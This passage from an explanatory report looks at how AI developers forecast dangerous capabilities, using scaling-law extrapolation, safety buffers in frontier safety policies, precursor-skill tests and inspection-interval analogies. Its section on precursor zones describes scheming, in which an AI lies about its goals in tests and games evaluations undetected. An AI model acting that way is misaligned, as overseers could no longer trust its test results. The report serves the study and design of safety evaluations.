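where *c* reflects how hard the problem is and *α* how quickly models improve with size. On suitable logarithmic scales this is a straight line. The researchers trained two series of models on different data, with between 30 million and 2.4 billion parameters, and used the smaller models in each series to forecast the largest. Their best method fitted a separate curve to each question, with some help from the probability that the models gave to the correct answer.

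| Task | Forecast | Actual | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code (first series) | 5.987% | 5.990% | 0.05% |
| Writing code (second series) | 4.402% | 4.279% | 3% |
| Reasoning about dates (second series) | 0.352% | 0.346% | 2% |
| Naming films from emoji (second series) | 0.311% | 0.261% | 19% |

The paper's summary gives the 0.05% error, the smallest of the four. Still, an ordinary test with 100 attempts would often have found no successes on the last two tasks, so even the forecast that was 19% off contained information that test would have missed. The forecasts covered a short range, since the largest model was only 1.6 times the size of the next largest, and it still failed at least 94% of the time on every task. Hu and colleagues did not test whether the formula holds until models master the tasks.

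The method failed on some tasks in the same study. Eight tasks required a model to pick up an unusual pattern from a few examples. On five of them, models improved faster than the formula allows, and the pace increased as models grew. A straight-line projection of such accelerating progress will predict that the ability arrives later than it does. On the other three tasks, the smallest models had no successes even at the limit.

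A long chain of steps does not explain the acceleration. Hu and colleagues prove that if every step improves according to the formula, the whole chain improves more and more slowly relative to the formula, because the hardest step comes to dominate. They suggest that a model may contain several methods for solving a problem, and that a method that is useless in small models improves faster than the others and eventually overtakes them. Their data fit this idea, but they call their test of it superficial. If they are right, early scores may come from a method that later models no longer use.

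The approach also does not suit multiple-choice questions, where lucky guesses hide small improvements, and it needs a quick automatic check of each answer. A computer can easily test 100,000 short programs, but if one attempt at a cyber attack takes an hour, 100,000 attempts would take more than eleven years of machine time. Nobody could repeat laboratory work that many times.

Extrapolation could reduce the number of attempts needed. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones and colleagues (2025) estimate how likely each request in a modest sample is to produce a harmful response. They then use the trend among the most dangerous requests to forecast how bad the worst one will be in a set up to about a thousand times as large. This can reveal a danger that a small test would miss but millions of users would eventually find. The method assumes that users' requests resemble those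 in the test, which may not be true of determined attackers. More importantly, it forecasts the effects of heavier use of the same model, and does not show what the next model will be able to do unless someone repeats the exercise for a series of models and tracks the results.

Researchers can also estimate how likely a rare output is by choosing inputs that make it more likely and then correcting for that choice. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) compared four methods and found that two of this kind worked best. But it studied single-token outputs, and a dangerous task may take many thousands of tokens.

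### When partial success does not track the final skill

All of these scores depend on the tester's budget, whether in money, time or tokens. METR (2026), in a review of ways to measure ability, starts from curves that show how an AI agent's score and a human's score on a task rise with the budget. A single score is one point on such a curve. If one model completes 9 steps on a small budget and its successor completes 15 on a large one, the gain may come mostly from the larger budget, so a trend is meaningful only if testers hold the budget constant or report the whole curve.

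Some tasks have no sensible way to award partial credit. A model looking for a single flaw in a program either finds it or does not, and how much of the code it has read doesn't show how close it is. Testers can measure how often it succeeds over many attempts, but that rate stays at zero until it first succeeds. Other tasks divide easily into steps, but the number of steps a model gets right is a poor guide to the final result. A model might have learned nearly all of a laboratory procedure from textbooks but lack the one piece of practical knowledge that makes it work. It would score over 90% and still be far from success.

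Partial scores can also make a model look further from danger than it is. Barnett and Thiergart describe a model that narrowly fails at every component of a dangerous skill. It may appear safe, but it could learn what it lacks from a user's instructions and examples, without further training, and might then start succeeding at all the components at about the same time.

Testers can check for these problems by looking back at earlier models to see whether completed tasks followed a rise in partial scores. They have no such record for the most dangerous tasks, which no model has yet completed. For those, they have to rely on easier tasks of the same kind, or on latent scales that combine results from many tasks, and assume that the same relationship will hold for the harder tasks.

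## Setting the alarm below the dangerous level

The simplest reply to the critics is to keep the pass-fail test but have it trigger at a lower level of capability. A car's fuel light works this way. It is either on or off, but it gives useful warning because it comes on with a gallon or two left. The driver still has to know roughly how far the car goes on a gallon and how far away the next gas station is. For an AI developer, the remaining fuel corresponds to the safety buffer, the gap between the level at which the alarm sounds and the capability threshold.

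### Anthropic's sixfold buffer

Anthropic's first safety policy, from September 2023, contains the most exact version of this idea. Anthropic worried that a model could go from clearly safe to over the threshold between two rounds of testing, because developers train models in discrete sizes and serious tests take time. It therefore designed its tests to trigger before a model reached the threshold. It aimed for a sixfold buffer in effective compute and promised to test again after every fourfold increase.

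A model's effective compute is the training compute that older methods would have needed to match its performance. If a developer trains a model with 10 units of compute, but older methods would have needed 40 to match it, its effective compute is 40. Anthropic proposed tracking this through measures such as a model's error in predicting text it was not trained on.

Suppose the alarm level is 1 on this scale, which puts the threshold at 6. In the worst case, a test runs just before the model reaches 1 and doesn't trigger the alarm. The next test, at about 4, triggers it, leaving only a 1.5-fold rise before the threshold (6 ÷ 4). In the best case, a test runs exactly when the model reaches 1, leaving the full sixfold rise. Typically, the alarm is triggered at about 2, leaving a threefold rise.

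For the threshold on acting autonomously, the policy gave five sample tasks that would each take a human expert two to eight hours, such as planting a hidden behavior in an open model or adding a feature to a web program. A model needed only one success in ten tries to get credit for a task, because Anthropic expected that developers could easily improve a model that succeeds that often. The alarm sounded if the model got credit for at least half of the tasks. This alarm is sensitive. If the five tasks are equally hard and independent, a model that succeeds in 10% of its tries would set it off about three times in four, and a model that succeeds in 5% would set it off about one time in three.

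If the alarm went off, Anthropic would pause training unless the next level of security was already in place. It would then work out how close the model really was to the dangerous threshold. If the model was close, training would stay paused until the security was ready. If the model had already crossed the threshold, the company would lock down the weights and consider deleting them.

### How long the buffer lasts

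Safeguards take months to build, so a buffer in effective compute has to be turned into time. If effective compute grows by a factor *G* each year, the number of months it takes to grow by a factor *x* is

*t* = 12 × ln(*x*) / ln(*G*)

The table below uses the ninefold baseline and the 81-fold doubled pace from the current policy of Anthropic.

| | Rise in effective compute | Months at 9× a year | Months at 81× a year |
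|---|---|---|---|
| Whole buffer | 6× | 9.8 | 4.9 |
| Between tests | 4× | 7.6 | 3.8 |
| Guaranteed remainder | 1.5× | 2.2 | 1.1 |

When progress doubles in speed, all three times halve. The time that engineers need to build a safeguard may not change at all.

The test itself also takes time, especially if testers have to train the model further to draw out its abilities. The general rule is therefore

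guaranteed lead time = time to cross the buffer − time between tests − time the test takes

If a test takes a month, the guaranteed lead time is 1.2 months at the baseline rate and about three days at double speed.

It would be unfair to say the scheme failed by its own standard. Anthropic made the buffer larger than the test interval so that training could safely continue during a test, and it relied on the pause to provide time for everything else. The buffer improves on an alarm at the threshold because a developer that stops inside it has a model that is not yet dangerous, so even a thief who copies the weights does not get a model that crosses the threshold. But the pause does not stop other developers, and it works only if the company keeps its promise to pause.

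The policy also required a test every three months, to catch improvements from fine-tuning and better tools. If each of these was a full test, the alarm would come with at least 6.8 months left at the baseline rate (9.8 − 3), before subtracting the time for the test. But a fixed interval does not shrink when progress speeds up. Anthropic later lengthened the interval to six months. With the old buffer, that would leave 3.8 months at the baseline rate, but at double that rate the alarm could come more than a month after the model crossed the threshold. One commentary on the change, *Anthropic announcing our updated responsible scaling policy*, accepted six months for the time being but warned that a test from the last six months that raised no alarm would offer little reassurance once models were closer to danger and progress was faster.

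Yearly averages also don't show what happens while a single model is training. If a developer uses computing power at a steady rate, a run that reaches 4 on the scale after 60 days reaches 6 after 90, so the last 1.5-fold rise takes 30 days instead of 2.2 months. Anthropic planned to test large models partway through training for this reason, though it cautioned that an unfinished model may lack abilities that later fine-tuning would bring out.

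The rule can also be run backwards, to find how large a buffer would have to be if nobody paused. With *I* for the rise between tests, and *R* and *D* for the response time and the duration of a test in months, the buffer must be at least

*B* = *I* × *G*^((*R* + *D*)/12)

The next table assumes a test after every fourfold rise and a month for each test.

| Response time | Buffer needed at 9× a year | Buffer needed at 81× a year |
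|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 8× | 17× |
| 6 months | 14× | 52× |
| 12 months | 43× | 470× |
| 20 months | 190× | 8,700× |

The last row uses the twenty months that passed before Anthropic switched on its biological safeguards. A sixfold buffer is far too small for a delay anywhere near that long. Doubling the buffer adds less than four months of warning at the baseline rate of progress, and less than two if progress is twice as fast.

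### What a buffer has to be measured in

Critics of pass-fail tests can point out that every line of this arithmetic uses numbers that a pass-fail test does not provide. To place an alarm at one-sixth of the dangerous level, a developer needs a scale, the positions of both levels on it, and a growth rate to turn the gap into months.

Anthropic's scheme included a graded measure, effective compute, which determined when to test, while the pass-fail result determined whether to stop. Anthropic said it had chosen the 50% criterion to implement the buffer, but the policy did not show that a model that gets credit for half the tasks has one-sixth of the effective compute of a dangerous one. Showing this would have required a curve relating task scores to effective compute, extended to a level that no model had reached.

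An error here matters a great deal when the buffer is narrow. If the true gap was threefold instead of sixfold, it was smaller than the fourfold interval between tests, and a model could be a third past the threshold when the alarm sounded. At the baseline rate, that is 1.6 months too late.

Effective compute is also a measure of general ability. Two models that predict ordinary text equally well may differ in how well they break into computers, if one has had much more training in it. A buffer that is sixfold for one danger may therefore be twofold or twentyfold for another.

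Anthropic dropped the fixed sixfold buffer in October 2024. It wrote that the science of testing was "not currently mature enough to make confident predictions about the precise buffer" it should require, though it still regarded this as a goal. Instead, it asked for informal estimates of how further scaling and research would change a model's performance on the same tasks. This is closer to the forecasting that critics want, but less exact than the sixfold figure had seemed.

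Defenders can answer that a wide buffer need not be precise, so one rough growth rate and a generous margin are enough, and these are much easier to get than a forecast for every dangerous skill. The arithmetic partly supports them. Suppose a developer wants twenty months of notice and sets a 190-fold buffer for ninefold yearly growth. If the true buffer is only half as large, the developer still gets 16 months. If effective compute actually grows 27-fold a year, it gets 13. Both fall short of the target but are far better than no notice, and the developer could widen the buffer to allow for such errors. With a sixfold buffer, the same errors would eliminate most or all of the notice.

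A wide buffer below the dangerous level therefore works only if someone keeps the estimate of capability growth up to date, which requires graded measures. A developer that set its margin in a year of slow growth and then looked only at pass-fail results would not notice if growth doubled and the margin lasted half as long.

A safety buffer does not help if the dangerous ability arrives in one leap. Barnett and Thiergart describe a case in which it emerges without the earlier abilities that were supposed to set off the alarm, leaving no warning period. They consider the assumptions behind the buffer unjustified and point out that tests of current models cannot predict discontinuous progress. If Shah and colleagues are right that ability does not leap ahead of its inputs, a buffer measured in effective compute avoids this problem, but there is still no guarantee of how many months it will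 last.

The developers that adopted early alarms planned to use forecasts as well. Shah and colleagues write that developers can prepare safeguards "based on forecasts of when the threshold will be achieved". In its 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to forecast each new model's abilities internally before training began, including how likely the model was to reach the next threshold. These forecasts were not binding, and the policy did not specify how staff would make them.

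### Google DeepMind's alert thresholds

Google DeepMind has kept a safety buffer in its published framework but has never specified its size there. In the first version, from May 2024, Google DeepMind (2024) called its dangerous levels Critical Capability Levels and planned "early warning evaluations" with a "pass" condition, which a model would meet when it might reach a critical level before the next round of tests. The company aimed to test after every sixfold rise in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress, and to design the tests to leave "an adequate safety buffer".

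The definition is sensible because it ties the alarm to the date of the next test. It also requires a forecast, since judging whether a model might reach a level before the next test takes some idea of how fast models are improving. The company evidently knew this, because it listed forecasting the arrival of critical levels among its plans for future work.

The missing number matters more here than it would have for Anthropic, because the interval between tests was longer. At ninefold growth a year, a sixfold rise takes 9.8 months, so a sixfold buffer like Anthropic's would have guaranteed no lead time if the compute rule alone had set the schedule. To guarantee three months of notice after a month-long test, the buffer would have had to be about twelvefold.

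Later versions loosened the "pass" condition and renamed it an "alert threshold", which removed the confusion over what it means for a model to pass. The commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* dates the revisions to February 2025, September 2025 and April 2026. The April 2026 version lets Google base an alert threshold on experts' assessments and other information as well as test results. Staff can therefore consider a worrying trend that a fixed score would miss. But the alert is also less like an acceptance test, because outsiders cannot check an expert's impression as they can check whether a model completed three tasks out of five.

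*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a review by the organization SaferAI, gave the September 2025 version of Google's framework 10% for its commitments on how often to test. According to the review, the framework implied that testing would keep pace with progress but did not describe the safety buffer or what determined the frequency of tests. The framework scored 25% for how it accounted for improvements made after training. The reviewers had to guess that the buffer was meant to cover these improvements, and they asked for the forecasts or other methods Google used to ensure it was wide enough. The scores are for written commitments, so Google may have had good numbers internally. The April 2026 version still refers to "our safety buffer" without giving its size.

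That version added a second set of levels, called Tracked Capability Levels, below the critical ones. They cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, as well as automated AI research and misaligned models. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) explain in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, a company post updated for the new version, that these levels are meant to help spot "potential less extreme risks sooner".

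Unlike an alert threshold, which matters only as a warning of a critical level, a tracked level marks a point where a model may already pose a significant risk. Google therefore tests how close models are to tracked levels and applies safeguards in proportion. Reaching a tracked level also gives notice of the critical level above it, but how much notice depends on the distance between the two, which the framework does not quantify. The framework has no tracked levels yet for cyber attacks or harmful manipulation.

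*Towards AI-45° Law* (2024), a proposed roadmap for trustworthy AI, similarly puts a "yellow line" below the "red line" of extreme risk. Models below the yellow line would need only basic testing, while those above it would need stricter safety measures. The roadmap would place the yellow line according to a scientific consensus on where danger begins, but that consensus does not yet exist.

### When a developer moves the alarm

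If a model reaches an alert threshold, Google assesses how close it is to the critical level and draws up a response plan. If the company judges that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from that level, the plan may include changing the alert threshold. In that situation, the September 2025 version instead suggested adding assessments to show when stronger safeguards would be needed.

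There is a good case for letting a developer raise its alert threshold after an alarm. The first threshold is a guess about where danger begins, and the investigation that follows an alarm may produce the best evidence so far that the guess was too low. People soon ignore an alarm that sounds for every new model and that everyone knows to be wrong. A developer that could never change its threshold would also have a strong reason to start with a lax one. Google's policy also lets the company adjust the threshold if progress is so fast that the buffer is no longer adequate, which would normally mean making the alarm more sensitive.

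The buffer can disappear in steps that each look reasonable. Suppose a developer starts with a sixfold buffer, tests after every fourfold rise, and doubles the alarm level whenever it judges an alarm to be premature. If the capability threshold is where the developer first thought, the buffer shrinks to threefold after one such change and 1.5-fold after two. After the first change, the buffer is already smaller than the gap between tests, so a test is no longer guaranteed to trigger the alarm before the model crosses the threshold. The company making the judgment also bears the burden of leaving the alarm level where it is. And to judge that a model is "distant" from the threshold, it needs a measure of distance, which a pass-fail result doesn't provide.

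Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed something similar but required more formal steps. If the company found that it had set an alarm too cautiously, it could write new tests, but only after confirming that the model was not close to the threshold. It then had to revise the published policy, with its board's approval, before training could continue.

A developer that changes an alarm level is recalibrating only if it has learned something new about where danger begins. Otherwise, it is eroding the safeguard. Outsiders can judge which has happened only if the company publishes the old level, the new one and the evidence for the change. SaferAI's reviewers found that Google and xAI had both made their frameworks less specific between versions without explaining why, so observers couldn't tell whether the companies had learned something or weakened their safeguards. The reviewers contrasted this with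 Anthropic's 2026 rewrite, which removed a major commitment but came with a long public explanation. Critics can check an explanation like this, though providing one does not make the change safe.

### The price of a wide margin

An early alarm is supposed to sound before a model becomes dangerous, so an alarm for a model inside the buffer is correct. An alarm is false if the model is much further from the threshold than the buffer was meant to allow. Wide buffers make false alarms more likely because they tie the alarm to modest abilities whose link to the danger is harder to establish.

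Under Anthropic's 2023 policy, for example, a model that got credit for half the tasks in the autonomy test would have needed the next level of safeguards. In October 2024 the company concluded that the abilities it had first chosen did not justify those safeguards. It said it had wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threat. The original alarm could therefore have halted training over a danger that the company no longer believed was there. Anthropic also abandoned tests fixed in advance because they could be too cautious as well as miss new risks.

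A wide buffer takes a long time to cross. At ninefold growth a year, the 190-fold buffer lasts about 29 months. A developer that releases a model every six months would see four or five models in a row set off the alarm before one became dangerous. The first alarm is informative, but every later model in the buffer gets the same result, so the developer can't tell whether the latest one has just entered the buffer or is about to leave it. Setting the criterion lower therefore moves the original problem to an earlier date. People get time to prepare, but they can't tell from the test how much of it is left.

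Whether an alarm this early is worthwhile depends on what it requires. Few companies would pause for 29 months because of a model that is probably harmless, and customers would lose out if a developer restricted useful biology or programming that long before it had to. But an alarm could require the company to hire security engineers, start designing filters and notify the government. These steps take the longest, and they do little harm if the danger turns out to be far away. Anthropic moved in this direction when it turned the autonomy threshold into a "checkpoint". Reaching it leads to more testing and faster preparation but doesn't automatically require the stronger safeguards.

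A developer could then use a wide buffer for preparation and a narrow one for pausing, with a separate alarm for each. If the distance between the two alarms is known, the developer could also roughly estimate the rate of progress. For example, if the second alarm is set at six times the effective compute of the first and sounds five months later, progress is about twice as fast as the baseline rate, and the developer has about half the remaining notice it had planned for.

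## Testing for precursor skills

A safety buffer lowers the alarm level for the dangerous ability itself. This is hard when nobody is allowed to test the ability directly, or when every model scores zero until shortly before one succeeds. A developer can instead test for a precursor skill. This test can still be pass-fail, because a pass gives warning of the dangerous ability.

Pistillo and Stix (2024), in *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing*, illustrate precursor skills with burglary. To rob a vault, a thief must be able to pick locks, which requires skill with tools, which in turn requires good hand-eye coordination. They call these "but for" skills because the thief could not do the job without them. A test that finds such a skill missing is therefore more informative than one that finds it present. Someone who can't pick locks can't rob the vault, but the ability to pick locks doesn't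 show that someone is a thief, since locksmiths have it too.

### A ladder for automated AI research

Suppose a developer worries about AI systems that could do most of the work of AI research. It tests models on three skills: fixing a bug, reproducing a published paper's results, and running a whole research project, which represents the capability threshold. Each test raises an alarm if a model succeeds in at least half its attempts.

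Ready-made tasks exist for testing the simpler precursor skills. In a 2024 protocol for testing how well AI systems act on their own, METR sorted tasks by how long they take a person. Small debugging problems typically take about 8 minutes, and reproducing a machine-learning paper takes about 8 hours. A research project could easily take three months, longer than any task in METR's collection.

In Barnett and Thiergart's procedure, the developer works out how future AI systems could cause harm, picks skills that would appear before those systems could do so, and designs tasks that stand in for those skills. Testers then try to get the model to do the tasks. If it ever succeeds, the developer stops development or deployment until it has taken precautions. In the example, the developer might respond to an alarm for bug-fixing only by testing more closely. It would respond to an alarm for reproducing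 papers by securing the weights, while no model could yet run a project.

### When a precursor gives warning

The procedure works only if the dangerous ability requires the precursor, the precursor appears first, the gap between them is long enough to give warning, and the test elicits the precursor.

A precursor test can miss a dangerous model if the danger does not require the precursor skill. For example, a model that couldn't follow a research paper might still speed up AI research a great deal by trying thousands of small changes to a training program and keeping whatever works. METR concedes that its tasks would miss a dangerous model that knew nothing about software engineering but was very good at everything else. People can also combine models. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* gives the example of one model that is good at ideas and another that is good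 at carrying them out, which together overcome obstacles that would stop either alone. Barnett and Thiergart think that testers who understand attackers well might be able to defend the assumption that the precursor is necessary for human misuse. The assumption is much harder to defend for an AI system acting on its own, which may find a route that no human would think of.

A required skill cannot arrive later than the ability that needs it, but the two can arrive together. Barnett and Thiergart point out that this could happen if a third factor produces both. For example, if models fail at both reproducing papers and running projects because they lose track of their work after an hour, better memory might give the next model both abilities at once. Some sequences are fairly safe to predict. A model will probably be able to write simple programs before it can hide a back door in a complicated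 one, for instance. But there is no good general method for predicting which ability will come first.

The gap between the precursor skill and the dangerous one must also be longer than the time between tests, as with a safety buffer. Suppose models learn to run projects four months after they learn to reproduce papers, and the developer tests every six months. If the precursor is equally likely to appear at any time between tests, there is a one-in-three chance that the next test is more than four months away. In that case, the same round of testing detects both skills, and the precursor gives no advance warning.

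Weak elicitation shortens the warning that a precursor test gives. If a model could reproduce papers in January but testers don't find the right prompts and tools until May, they have lost four months of warning. METR judges elicitation by whether another team could quickly and predictably get better results. It regards a month of effort without large gains as moderately good evidence that nobody else will find large gains easily. However, a model that fails with today's tools may succeed with later ones, and a new technique could bring out the precursor and the dangerous ability at the same time.

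Barnett and Thiergart conclude that developers cannot currently justify these assumptions rigorously. This is a strong objection to treating a negative precursor test as permission to build a larger model, but a weaker one to using precursors as one source of warning, since a warning that usually comes early is still useful.

### A gap that someone measured

The time between a precursor and the ability it precedes is rarely known. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, measured it in 30 small language models that had the same settings but different random starting points. The ability was copying, which means recognizing that a sequence has appeared before and predicting that it will continue the same way. The precursor, a component inside the model that looks back at the previous word, formed first in all 30 models, typically 975 training steps before copying began, or about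 15% of the training needed for copying to appear. Howe then applied the forecasting rule, unchanged, to new models with a different design or a different artificial language. Copying began within the predicted window in 19 out of 20.

An alarm based on the models' overall prediction error ranked them equally well, but it gave only 50 steps of notice, detecting the change as it happened. A precursor can therefore be useful even when another measure tracks the ability just as closely.

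The gap between the alarm and the ability varied, though. It more than doubled when Howe halved the learning rate, which controls how much a model changes at each step. The ratio of the step at which the ability arrived to the step at which the alarm sounded was steadier, typically about 1.19 across 80 runs. At that ratio, an alarm at step 5,000 would point to the ability arriving at step 5,950, and an alarm at step 10,000 would point to step 11,900.

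Howe had two advantages that AI developers lack. Earlier research had already identified the component that copying depends on, but nobody knows of such a component for most dangerous abilities. Small models are also cheap enough that researchers can train dozens of them, whereas a developer usually trains its largest model only once.

### Rank without distance

A set of pass-fail tests can show more than any one of them. If the three research skills are in the right order, a model that can do one can also do all the easier ones, and only four results are possible:

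| Model | Fixes a bug | Reproduces a paper | Runs a project | Alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | silent | silent | silent | 0 |
| B | alarm | silent | silent | 1 |
| C | alarm | alarm | silent | 2 |
| D | alarm | alarm | alarm | 3 |

This is a Guttman scale, named after the social scientist Louis Guttman, who described it in 1944. On such a scale, the number of alarms determines the result of every test. If two alarms go off, the model can fix bugs and reproduce papers but can't run a project.

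A set of tests may not form a Guttman scale. For three pass-fail tests, the scale is the hypothesis that only four of the eight possible patterns of results occur. For six tests, it allows only 7 of 64 patterns. A developer can check the hypothesis by running the tests on many older models and counting the results that are out of order. If 20 models take six tests each and 6 of the 120 results are out of order, the scale reproduces 95% of the data.

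A well-ordered ladder is therefore already an ordinal scale, which partly answers the critics. When a model goes from setting off one alarm to two, developers know that one is left, but they can't tell from the table whether the model will set it off in two months or two years.

Recording when models gain each skill can help a developer estimate when the next will appear. If one model fixes bugs and another reproduces papers twelve months later, a developer might expect a model to run projects after another twelve. This assumes that the pace stays the same and that the next step is as large as the last. The steps are about equal in human working time, since going from 8 minutes to 8 hours is a 60-fold increase, and going from 8 hours to three months of full-time work is roughly the same. But METR warns that human working time is "not a great metric" of how hard a task is for a model. To find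 out whether the steps are equal, a developer needs a common scale of ability.

Even the order of the tasks may be wrong, because designers tend to rank them by how hard they seem to people. In *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026), a test on Indian financial regulation, annotators labeled questions easy, medium or hard by the number of reasoning steps. Only three of twelve models became steadily less accurate from easy to medium to hard. Difficulty for people was a better predictor in *The Shared Word* (2026), a study of Dutch word puzzles, where models generally did better on the puzzles that more people solved. Yet OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the puzzles for which none of the three human judgments was correct.

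The order is probably more reliable when the tasks differ as much as an 8-minute bug fix and a three-month project. METR still treats it as a red flag if a model completes 20% of month-long tasks but fails 30% of those that take only several minutes, and assumes that the overall score is misleading.

### Sorting precursors into zones

Pistillo and Stix want all developers to use the same ordered series of precursor skills. They would sort the precursors into zones by how close each brings a model to a red line, a level of risk that is unacceptable without adequate safeguards. Their example is scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. In the zone farthest from the red line, the system can reason about itself and achieve goals. Closer to the line, it understands that people oversee it and that it is less likely to succeed if they discover its goals.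 After that, it can lie about its goals or abilities in tests, and later it can do so under strong oversight. At the red line, it can game tests without anyone noticing. A test could hardly detect that last ability, so any warning of scheming has to come from the earlier zones.

Companies had already named some precursors in their policies. Pistillo and Stix object that these lists are incomplete, vary between companies, and include levels of ability that do not necessarily depend on one another. In their taxonomy, each skill must be necessary for the next. This is plausible for scheming, since a system can't see a need to undermine oversight until it understands that others can affect it. It is less clear whether research requires the ability to reproduce papers.

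Developers would tell a government AI safety institute about each precursor as soon as internal tests found it, before deploying the model. The institutes would protect this information more strictly as models approached the red line, classifying it if necessary, and would share it with institutes in other countries. Practice at the time was much slower. OpenAI released GPT-4o on 14 May 2024 and published its safety report on the model almost three months later, on 8 August. Sharing results early gives a government the same lead time as the developer, although it doesn't make the tests detect a precursor any sooner.

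A follow-up paper, *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025), proposes that companies tie their safeguards to a standard list of precursors. It acknowledges that experts may disagree about which skills lead to catastrophe, and that an international standard usually takes about three years to develop. (At ninefold growth a year, effective compute would rise 729-fold in that time.) The paper responds that developers could begin with the precursors they already agree on and let standards bodies improve the list later.

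### Early alarms and separate parts

An alarm based on precursor skills can go off so long before any danger that people learn to ignore it. Barnes reported that, in early tests of language models as independent agents, the models could not carry out the dangerous activities but already succeeded at several of the necessary components. An alarm triggered by those components would have been correct but of little use in predicting when the danger would arrive.

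Commercially useful skills are especially likely to cause this problem. Developers train models to fix bugs because customers want it, so models may get good at debugging while they are still far from doing research. Howe reproduced this on a small scale with an artificial language in which looking at the previous word, a precursor to copying, was useful in itself. Ten models could not learn to copy, but all ten developed the precursor, so every alarm was false. The false alarms disappeared when Howe also required an early sign of copying in the model's behavior. This sign was graded, so the fix relied on the kind of evidence that critics of pass-fail tests recommend.

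The opposite error is to test each skill separately and feel reassured because no single result is alarming. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns that several moderate abilities may be enough when someone combines them in a suitable workflow. A model that is mediocre at planning experiments, writing code and analyzing results might still complete a research project if another program divided up the work and checked each step.

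Good results on one part of a task can also exaggerate the danger. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 guide from a Washington think tank, describes a study in which non-experts wrote plans for recovering a virus. The odds of writing a feasible plan were 4.7 times as high for those with an AI model as for those with only the internet. But in a laboratory trial with 153 participants, AI had no significant effect on whether people completed a multistage procedure. The trial used models from mid-2025, so its result may not hold for later models.

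The distance from a precursor skill to a dangerous capability also depends on who is using the model. CSIS compares the path to danger to a ladder on which each person or group already has some rungs in place. A well-equipped laboratory may lack only one skill that a model can supply, while a novice with the same model still lacks materials, equipment and practice. The same warning can therefore come late for the laboratory and years early for the novice.

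### Adding harder rungs

Defenders of precursor tests reply that developers can add harder tests as models master the easier ones. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, agrees that easy tests are reassuring only while models fail them. He suggests starting with a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that anyone could run within about a year. For biological weapons, a model might have to guide an amateur through a harmless task that is as difficult as making such a weapon. Designers can then build cheaper tests of the skills this task requires. A model that fails a cheap test would probably fail the limit eval too, so developers can put off the limit eval until models do well on the cheap tests.

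A test of the whole task also reduces the problem of testing components separately, because the model has to combine its skills to succeed. The Frontier Model Forum describes a similar progression from automated benchmarks, through tests of specific bottlenecks, to simulations of large parts of an attack. The simulations don't rely on experts identifying the right bottlenecks, but they are too expensive to run on every model.

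METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for companies trailing the leading developers, turns this progression into a rule. A company begins with cheap benchmarks and starts full testing once a model reaches any of the preset scores. The template also includes forecasts of the training compute needed to reach those scores. For each danger, the company would also publish the score below which it is confident that the danger is absent and its best estimate of what a dangerous model would score. Outsiders could then see roughly where a new model falls between the two.

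Harder tests take time to build, and they are useful only if they are ready before they are needed. Open Philanthropy had been funding new tests for AI agents since late 2023 and still described more demanding ones as an urgent need. A company that replaces its tests after an alarm could also choose ones that produce the result it wants, so METR recommends that independent experts examine the new tests.

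Eventually there are no harder tests to add. Karnofsky argues that once a model does well on the hardest test anyone can run, there is no practical way to show that it lacks the dangerous ability, and the developer should act on the strong possibility that the model has it.

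## Testing more often

The third reply to the critics is to keep the test as it is and run it more often. The best precedent is aircraft maintenance. Inspectors look for cracks at set intervals so that mechanics can repair a part before it breaks, and they need only report whether they found one. But engineers need to know a lot about cracks to choose the interval, and AI developers know much less about dangerous capabilities.

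### How engineers set an inspection interval

Many parts show a detectable fault some time before they break. The potential failure (P) is the point when an inspector could first find the fault, and the functional failure (F) is the point when the part stops doing its job. Engineers call the time between them the P-F interval. It is part of a maintenance planning method that Nowlan and Heap of United Airlines set out for the US Department of Defense in *Reliability-Centered Maintenance*.

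The Reliabilityweb trade article *RCM On Condition Task Interval Determination* lists four conditions for relying on inspections. There must be a clear sign of potential failure, the P-F interval must be reasonably consistent, it must be practical to inspect at intervals shorter than the P-F interval, and enough time must remain after an inspector finds the fault to act on it. The usual rule is to inspect at half the P-F interval, so that at least half the interval remains at the first inspection after the fault appears.

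Inspectors sometimes miss a fault, so for dangerous failures the US Navy uses a stricter rule. If each inspection finds the fault with probability *θ*, and one miss does not make the next more likely, the chance that *n* inspections all miss it is (1 − *θ*)^*n*. Setting this equal to the acceptable risk *A* gives the number of inspections needed, and dividing the P-F interval by that number gives the time between them:

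*n* = ln(*A*) / ln(1 − *θ*)

Reliabilityweb applies this formula to a structure with twelve hidden bolts, which might collapse and kill its operator if any four came undone. The maintenance team estimates that four would come undone two years after the first starts to loosen. An inspector notices a loosening bolt 90% of the time, and the owner accepts a 1 in 100,000 chance of collapse. The formula gives five inspections in two years, or one about every five months, whereas the usual rule would have allowed a year between inspections.

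The inspector in this example only reports whether a bolt is loose. The forecast comes from the two-year estimate, which the team made before any inspection.

Aircraft inspectors use the same reasoning for fatigue cracks, which grow a little each time a part bears a load. Since 1978, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has required new airplane types to meet standards based on crack growth, and since the 1980s it has required operators of most large transport airplanes to run inspection programs. According to the FAA's *Airworthiness standards*, manufacturers and airlines have also used the method successfully on older airplanes. The FAA's *Aging Airplane Safety* (2005) cites that success as a reason to extend the requirement. The FAA's judgment that the method works rests on decades of use, not on a controlled comparison.

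### What engineers know about cracks

Engineers can set these intervals because they have measured how cracks grow. For many metals, the growth in each loading cycle is roughly proportional to

(*S*√*a*)^*m*

where *a* is the length of the crack, *S* is the range of stress in each cycle, and *m* is a constant that laboratories measure for each material. This is a simplified form of Paris's law. With *m* = 4, a realistic value for some aluminum alloys, a crack grows from 2 mm to 50 mm in about half the time it takes to grow from 1 mm to 50 mm. An airline that can find cracks half as long can therefore wait about twice as long between inspections. If heavier use raises the stress by 20%, the cracks grow twice as fast and the airline has to halve the interval.

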